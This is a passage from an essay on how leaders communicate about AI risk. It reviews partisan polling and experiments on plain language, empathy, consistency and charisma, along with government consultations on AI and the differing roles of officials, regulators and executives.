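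The statements brought people's views closer together because they mostly influenced people who had initially disagreed with them. The optimistic statement reduced support for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic one increased worry about jobs mostly among optimists. Battiston and colleagues argue that a party looking for a divisive issue therefore gains little from AI, especially while nobody knows who will win or lose from it. However, the statements increased polarisation among people over 65, people who were neither working nor studying, and people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI.

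When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention. With roughly 750 people per group, the margin of error on a difference is about five points, so an effect of three or four points could have gone unnoticed. Trump's election and the collapse of the German government had also happened between the two surveys. Still, the result gives leaders little reason to expect one speech to change opinion permanently.

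### Are party leaders changing that?

Battiston and colleagues used an invented politician so that participants wouldn't take the statement for a real leader's speech. That was a sensible way to test the arguments, but it removed the cue that usually divides voters, which is hearing that their own side's leader supports something and the other side's opposes it. By September 2026 Americans had such a cue, because Trump had publicly rejected a slowdown.

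The parties seem to have moved apart. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be concerned about AI from 2021, but by June 2025 the two were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to a Pew summary, *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Around the start of June 2026, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In late September, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought so. YouGov's September poll had a similar gap on a different question, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious.

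We would expect roughly this pattern if Republicans were following Trump. But the five-point and 22-point gaps come from different pollsters, who may also have sorted independents differently. Part of the division is also older. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, on a poll from January 2026, already found Democrats more likely to say that AI was moving too fast. In Annenberg's first wave, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. By the summer those figures had risen to 80% and 58%, so the parties weren't drifting apart on regulation before the autumn.

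Democrats may also have become more worried because a president they distrust now oversees AI policy. This partisan effect would not require leaders to say anything about AI risk. AP-NORC found that 67% of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

Most Republican voters still say AI is moving too fast, and most want the government to keep it under human control and protect workers, so they haven't simply adopted Trump's position. The argument about China is also less persuasive than Trump assumes in his speeches. Quinnipiac found that 69% of Americans thought it important to stay ahead of China, but when Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% prioritized safe and responsible development over staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% chose the reverse.

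Republicans are also getting mixed messages. Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, has called for federal action on AI, as has the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI yet. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans more and 39% neither.

Researchers could test the effect of these cues by repeating Battiston and colleagues' experiment with real names. Republicans would read the same argument for slowing down, but some would also learn that Trump opposes it, some that Bannon wants federal action, and some neither. If support fell sharply in the first group, an AI executive who warns the public would have to overcome party loyalty as well as doubt about his motives.

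## Which leadership skills and speaking styles does research support?

Speakers can choose how they talk, even though they can't do much about their audience's party loyalties or their company's financial interests. Guides to crisis leadership recommend plain language, empathy, consistency, openness about changing one's mind, listening and sometimes charisma. Researchers have tested some of these skills in good experiments, but the evidence for others is mostly stories about admired leaders. Consultancies also publish surveys in which executives name the qualities of a good leader. These surveys are weak evidence because they record what executives admire, and many consultancies sell training in the same qualities.

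The COVID-19 pandemic is the best recent test of how leaders speak under uncertainty. Heads of government and health officials had to address the public before anyone knew how dangerous the virus was. But they could ask people to take immediate precautions, such as staying at home, which people who speak about AI can rarely do.

### Plain language

In a 2019 experiment, Olivia Bullock and other communication researchers gave 650 Americans short texts about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of human tissue. Some texts used technical terms and others used everyday words. People found the technical versions harder to follow, and this difficulty made them resist the message more, see the technology as riskier and support it less. In a companion paper, the researchers reported that defining the terms didn't remove the difficulty.

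This finding should transfer well to AI, because the texts were about new technologies and people have to understand a message before its source or proposed remedy can matter. Instead of saying that there was no "plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", Hubinger could have written that nobody yet knows how to make sure an AI much smarter than people would do what people want. That version is longer, but a non-expert could repeat it to a friend.

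Familiar examples can make a message easier to follow but still mislead. Kirkpatrick advises speakers to avoid jargon and explain AI with present-day examples, such as spam filters and phones that unlock when they recognise a face. Those examples work for a talk about farm software, but a listener who pictures a spam filter will find it harder to understand why anyone worries about AI agents that break into other companies' computers.

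### Empathy

Some of the best experimental evidence on empathy comes from medicine. In 1999, Linda Fogarty and colleagues showed 210 women, many of them breast-cancer survivors, a video of a doctor explaining treatment options. Some saw a version with about 40 extra seconds in which the doctor acknowledged how hard the situation was and promised support. These women found the doctor warmer and felt less anxious afterwards than the others, but the extra seconds didn't affect which treatment they preferred.

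Empathy may be more useful to a leader who wants to reassure people than to one who wants them to act. Reassurance helps after an incident, when frightened people need to take in instructions. But a speaker who wants voters to demand a law may not want to calm them.

Evidence from the pandemic is weaker. *A Failure to Communicate?*, a review of American messaging on COVID-19, recommends that leaders express empathy early, but warns that doing so does harm when they privately break the rules they ask others to follow. It cites Texas lieutenant governor Dan Patrick's remark that "there are more important things than living" as an example of indifference. The review draws on cases, so it can't show how much a kinder remark would have helped.

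An AI executive has a harder job than the doctor in the video, who was offering to help with an illness she hadn't caused. An executive who sympathises with people who fear losing their jobs may be selling the software that replaces them. His sympathy would probably be more convincing if it cost him something, for example if his company paid for retraining.

### Consistency

On 22 May 2020, British newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven 260 miles from London during a lockdown. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues, who were already surveying tens of thousands of people about the pandemic, found that confidence in the government's handling of it fell sharply in England over the next few days. Confidence in the Scottish and Welsh governments, which set their own rules, did not fall comparably. England was also relaxing its lockdown at the time, but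 the comparison is still good evidence that the scandal caused much of the drop.

Leaders can also contradict health advice openly. *The language of crisis*, a paper on American governors, cites a study of Brazil, whose president publicly played down the virus and the need for distancing. Afterwards, people distanced less in areas that strongly supported him, relative to other areas, because his supporters were more likely to follow him.

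Consistency between speakers is a poor goal for communicating AI risk. Health officials can agree on a message about hand-washing because the evidence is clear, but Amodei and Trump disagree about whether to slow AI development. A joint statement vague enough for both to sign would hide that disagreement from the public.

Consistency between words and conduct transfers much better, because audiences can judge it without knowing anything about AI. For example, journalists can explain in one sentence how Brockman's election spending conflicts with what Altman told the Security Council about the role of governments.

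### Explaining a change of position

Leaders who change their minds usually lose public support, but a good explanation reduces the loss. In a 2012 experiment, Michael Levendusky and Michael Horowitz asked Americans about an imaginary president who threatened to use force and then backed down. He lost less approval if he said that new information had led him to reconsider.

An official's explanation for changing advice is harder to believe when the original advice claimed too much. In February 2020, the US surgeon general told Americans to stop buying masks, saying that masks didn't protect the general public and that health workers needed them. In April, the CDC recommended cloth face coverings, citing new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. If officials had given only the shortage of masks for health workers as their reason in February, they would have had less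 to take back.

Amodei follows this advice fairly well in his September essay, where he explains what he has learned from newer models since 2023. Altman's tone softened between 2023 and 2025 and hardened again in 2026. A listener who heard only his best-known remarks couldn't tell which new facts had prompted these changes, and might guess that he was responding to his audience instead.

Charisma may affect how closely people examine a contradiction. In *The influence of charismatic leadership on followers’ attentional processes*, Engelbert, van Elk and colleagues (2025) had people who cared about the environment watch videos of an actor speaking about climate change with or without charismatic technique. Participants then read messages that either matched or contradicted his earlier views. In the larger of two experiments (1,729 people), participants spent longer reading both kinds of message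 when the speaker was charismatic. They spent extra time on his contradictions only in an analysis that left out some variables. Most of the preregistered predictions failed, and reading time doesn't measure whether people forgave him.

### What admired leaders can't prove

A good outcome under an admired speaker doesn't show that the speaking caused it. Writers on leadership often recommend copying Angela Merkel and Jacinda Ardern, who won wide praise for how they spoke during the pandemic. But New Zealand is a remote island country that closed its border in March 2020, and it might have kept deaths low under a prime minister who spoke less well.

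*Comparing the language style of heads of state* analysed speeches and press conferences from February to August 2020. Trump used the most positive emotion, Merkel spoke most about the community, and Boris Johnson and the Swiss Federal Council were the most analytical. The study didn't measure what their audiences did, so it can't show whether any of these styles worked. Johnson and the Swiss Federal Council were similarly analytical, so that trait wouldn't explain any difference between British and Swiss death rates.

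Sergent and Stajkovic measured an outcome, deaths from COVID-19, and found that by 5 May 2020 American states with women governors had fewer than states with men. The women also expressed more empathy and confidence in their briefings. But only nine states had women governors, and the virus had hit New York and New Jersey, both led by men, early and hard. The difference in deaths could have come from empathy, but also from airports, population density, policy or luck.

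Such comparisons are even less useful for AI, because researchers can count deaths from a virus but not the AI catastrophes that a good speech prevented.

### The twelve charismatic tactics

*Just Words?* (Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues, 2021) treats charisma as a way of communicating through symbols, values and emotion, and breaks it down into tactics that researchers can add to a speech or remove. Nine of the tactics are verbal, and the examples of them below come from an imagined speech on AI.

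| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Metaphor | "We're driving faster than our headlights can reach." |
| Rhetorical question | "Would you board a plane that nobody had inspected?" |
| Story or anecdote | An engineer's account of the night an AI agent broke into her company |
| Contrast | "We should test these systems before release, not after they do damage." |
| Three-part list | "Test it, publish the results, fix it." |
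| Moral conviction | "It's wrong to take this risk with other people's lives." |
| The audience's own feelings | "You're tired of hearing that nobody asked you." |
| Ambitious goal | "By next summer, outsiders will test every frontier model." |
| Confidence in reaching it | "We made flying safe, and we can do this too." |

The three non-verbal tactics are gestures, facial expressions and an animated voice. The last two rows of the table overlap with efficacy, so a charismatic speech may persuade partly because it assures people that a response will work.

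Antonakis and colleagues tested the tactics in Birmingham in November 2013 on 106 temporary workers, who didn't know they were in an experiment. The workers had to stuff envelopes at home for a hospital's fundraising campaign. Before they left, a professional actor gave a five-minute talk on why the work mattered. One group heard a standard speech, which used verbal tactics 16 times in 41 sentences. Another heard a speech with nearly the same content and length that used them 44 times in 48 sentences, with far more gesture and facial expression. A third group heard the standard speech and earned an extra 12 pence for each envelope beyond 220.

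Workers who were paid a fixed wage and heard the standard speech returned 231 envelopes on average. The charismatic speech raised output by about 17%, and the bonus raised it by about 20%. The researchers randomly assigned 15 whole sessions rather than individual workers, so one or two unusually diligent groups could have affected the results more than the number of workers suggests. It is also unclear why the charismatic speech worked. When people watched recordings online, the charismatic version didn't make the job seem more meaningful or stir different emotions.

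The researchers then used a laboratory game in which four players repeatedly decide how much money to keep and how much to put into a common fund that benefits them all. This is closer to the politics of AI, where everyone gains from safety but each person has a reason to leave the effort to others. Charismatic speeches raised contributions at least slightly in all three experiments. The effect was clearest when people watched the speech together rather than alone, with contributions about 19% higher.

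*Effects of charismatic leadership and rewards on individual performance* (2020) reports two attempts by other researchers to repeat the envelope experiment, with mixed success. In the first, 118 participants watched videos instead of a live speaker, and the bonus raised output but charisma made no difference. In the second, which had 274 participants, charisma did raise output. The workers in the second study shared a culture with the people the charity helped, but the sample was also more than twice as large, so either change could explain the success.

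These conditions matter for AI speeches because most people watch them alone, as short clips on a phone. Many viewers also doubt that the speaker shares their values. And the Birmingham actor asked the workers to spend three hours on a task they had already agreed to do for a hospital, with no sign that he would profit from it.

Charisma may also do little to inform people. Antonakis and colleagues argue that the tactics make a message easier to remember, but Engelbert and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people remembered fewer details from a charismatic speech than from a neutral one. A listener might remember the headlights but forget what the law would require. The tactics also work for anyone, including an executive who wrongly insists that the danger is under control.

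### Can leaders learn it?

In *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti randomly assigned 34 managers at a Swiss company to charisma training or a control group. The training was a five-hour workshop with film scenes and practice speeches, followed by individual coaching. Three months later, colleagues who didn't know about the training rated the trained managers' charisma at an adjusted average of 3.01 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.87 for the control group. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for how charismatic each manager had seemed beforehand.

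In their other study, 41 business students gave a speech, learned the tactics and gave it again six weeks later. The study had no untrained comparison group, though the researchers tried to adjust for improvement from practice alone. The average effect across the two studies was 0.62 standard deviations. *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists the results of a 2026 replication by Klüser and colleagues as mixed. Trained leaders used more of the tactics and generally received better audience ratings, but not on every measure.

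More charisma isn't always better. The Psychologist warns that beginners who overuse charismatic tactics can parody themselves. BI Norwegian Business School (2021) describes research in which colleagues rated moderately charismatic leaders as more effective than highly charismatic ones. AI executives already face suspicions of salesmanship, so they have more reason than most to use these tactics sparingly.

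### Governors in the pandemic

The closest test of charisma on a frightened public is a study of American governors. Ulrich Jensen and colleagues used an algorithm to score 350 speeches for charisma, covering all 50 governors between February and May 2020, according to ASU News' *New study shows how charisma affects politicians’ ability to influence public behavior* (2023). When a governor used more charismatic language, more people stayed at home the next day. The team estimated that moderately more charisma could have saved thousands of lives.

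That estimate holds only if the charisma caused the behaviour, and governors' speeches were not assigned at random. A governor may speak with more passion on a day when the news gets worse and people would stay in anyway. Another problem is that the scoring algorithm treated words such as "must" and "should" as signs of moral conviction, so a governor who said "you must stay at home" could score higher simply for giving a firm instruction.

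In a laboratory experiment from the same study, conservatives who heard a charismatic appeal were particularly likely to believe that other people would comply, and this belief made them more willing to comply themselves. A speech about AI could change behaviour in a similar way, since a voter has more reason to phone a senator if she thinks thousands of others will.

Another comparison of American states found that a governor's recommendation to stay at home reduced movement about as much as a legal order did. Democratic-leaning counties responded more to recommendations from Republican governors than to those from Democratic governors. As in the 1966 experiment with the convicted criminal, people seem to have given more weight to advice they didn't expect from that speaker. A Republican who asks for AI regulation may have the same advantage with Democrats.

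### Listening and replying

Kirkpatrick advises listeners to make eye contact, repeat back what the other person said and check that they understood it. This suits a conversation, but a minister can't do it with millions of people, so governments invite written comments instead. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined three such invitations on AI.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
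|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Discussion paper on responsible AI | Draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Models whose inner settings anyone can download |
| Open for comment | 1 June–4 August 2023 | 29 January–6 February 2024 | 20 February–27 March 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Largest groups | Individuals 36%, firms 24% (of those published) | Academics 58%, private sector 25% | Individuals 74%, firms 9% |
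| What followed | Interim response; temporary expert group | Final roadmap six days after closing | Report that didn't show how comments had shaped it |

Australia received the most responses, but only about one for every 50,000 people. It also held a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 smaller meetings. In Colombia, the ministry didn't attach the draft to its call for comments, and at least one respondent had trouble finding it. The American notice contained nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, which few people without a professional interest would attempt.

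Aaronson and Moreno placed each government on a scale of public participation that runs from informing people to letting them decide. They found that all three had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but none had been responsive. This conclusion seems harsh on Australia, whose government linked public concerns to specific measures and set up an expert group partly because submissions had asked for specialised oversight. It fits Colombia better, where the ministry told the researchers that it had used the comments, but the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and didn't identify any changes.

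Aaronson and Moreno also argue that consultations like these are unlikely to build trust. This is plausible, since they cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people across its member countries think a government would be likely to adopt opinions given in a consultation, but they didn't measure trust before and after any of the three. A government shouldn't simply do what most submissions ask, because people who feel strongly are the most likely to write in. In the American case, anonymous contributors strongly favoured open models.

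A citizens' assembly avoids this problem by choosing members by lottery and giving them time to hear from experts. Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen people over three weekends in early 2024 to discuss AI and make recommendations for EU policy. An assembly lets its members do more than receive a warning, but everyone else has to judge it by whether the government responds.

Companies can listen too, and they can act on what they hear without passing a law. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its public models, which is a small change but one that participants can see. Anthropic asked participants how a chatbot should behave but didn't ask whether the company should build more powerful models.

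### Three different jobs

Unlike most people who speak about AI, elected officials can offer the public their vote on a law. But many officials know little more about AI than their audience does. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and a similar number in 2023. Across the two surveys, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Officials in that position should explain what they want to find out and who is advising them. Charismatic speaking techniques could make them sound more certain than they are.

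Regulators need charisma less than other officials or AI executives do. In *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance*, a study of several countries, people who trusted national and local institutions were more likely to wear masks and keep their distance, while trust in national political leaders predicted neither. The study can't show that trust caused the compliance, but it gives regulators a reason to protect their agency's reputation rather than build a personal following. A rousing speech against a company could also cause trouble if the regulator later has to judge that company's case and its lawyers quote the speech.

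A chief executive knows more than either of them about his company's models and can change them without anyone's permission. He also profits from them, so what he does will probably affect public trust more than how he speaks. The charisma experiments are more relevant when he addresses his own employees, because in them a live speaker asked paid workers to put more effort into a task. An executive could use the same tactics to persuade engineers, who could act the same afternoon, to report a model's strange behaviour even if the report delays a release.
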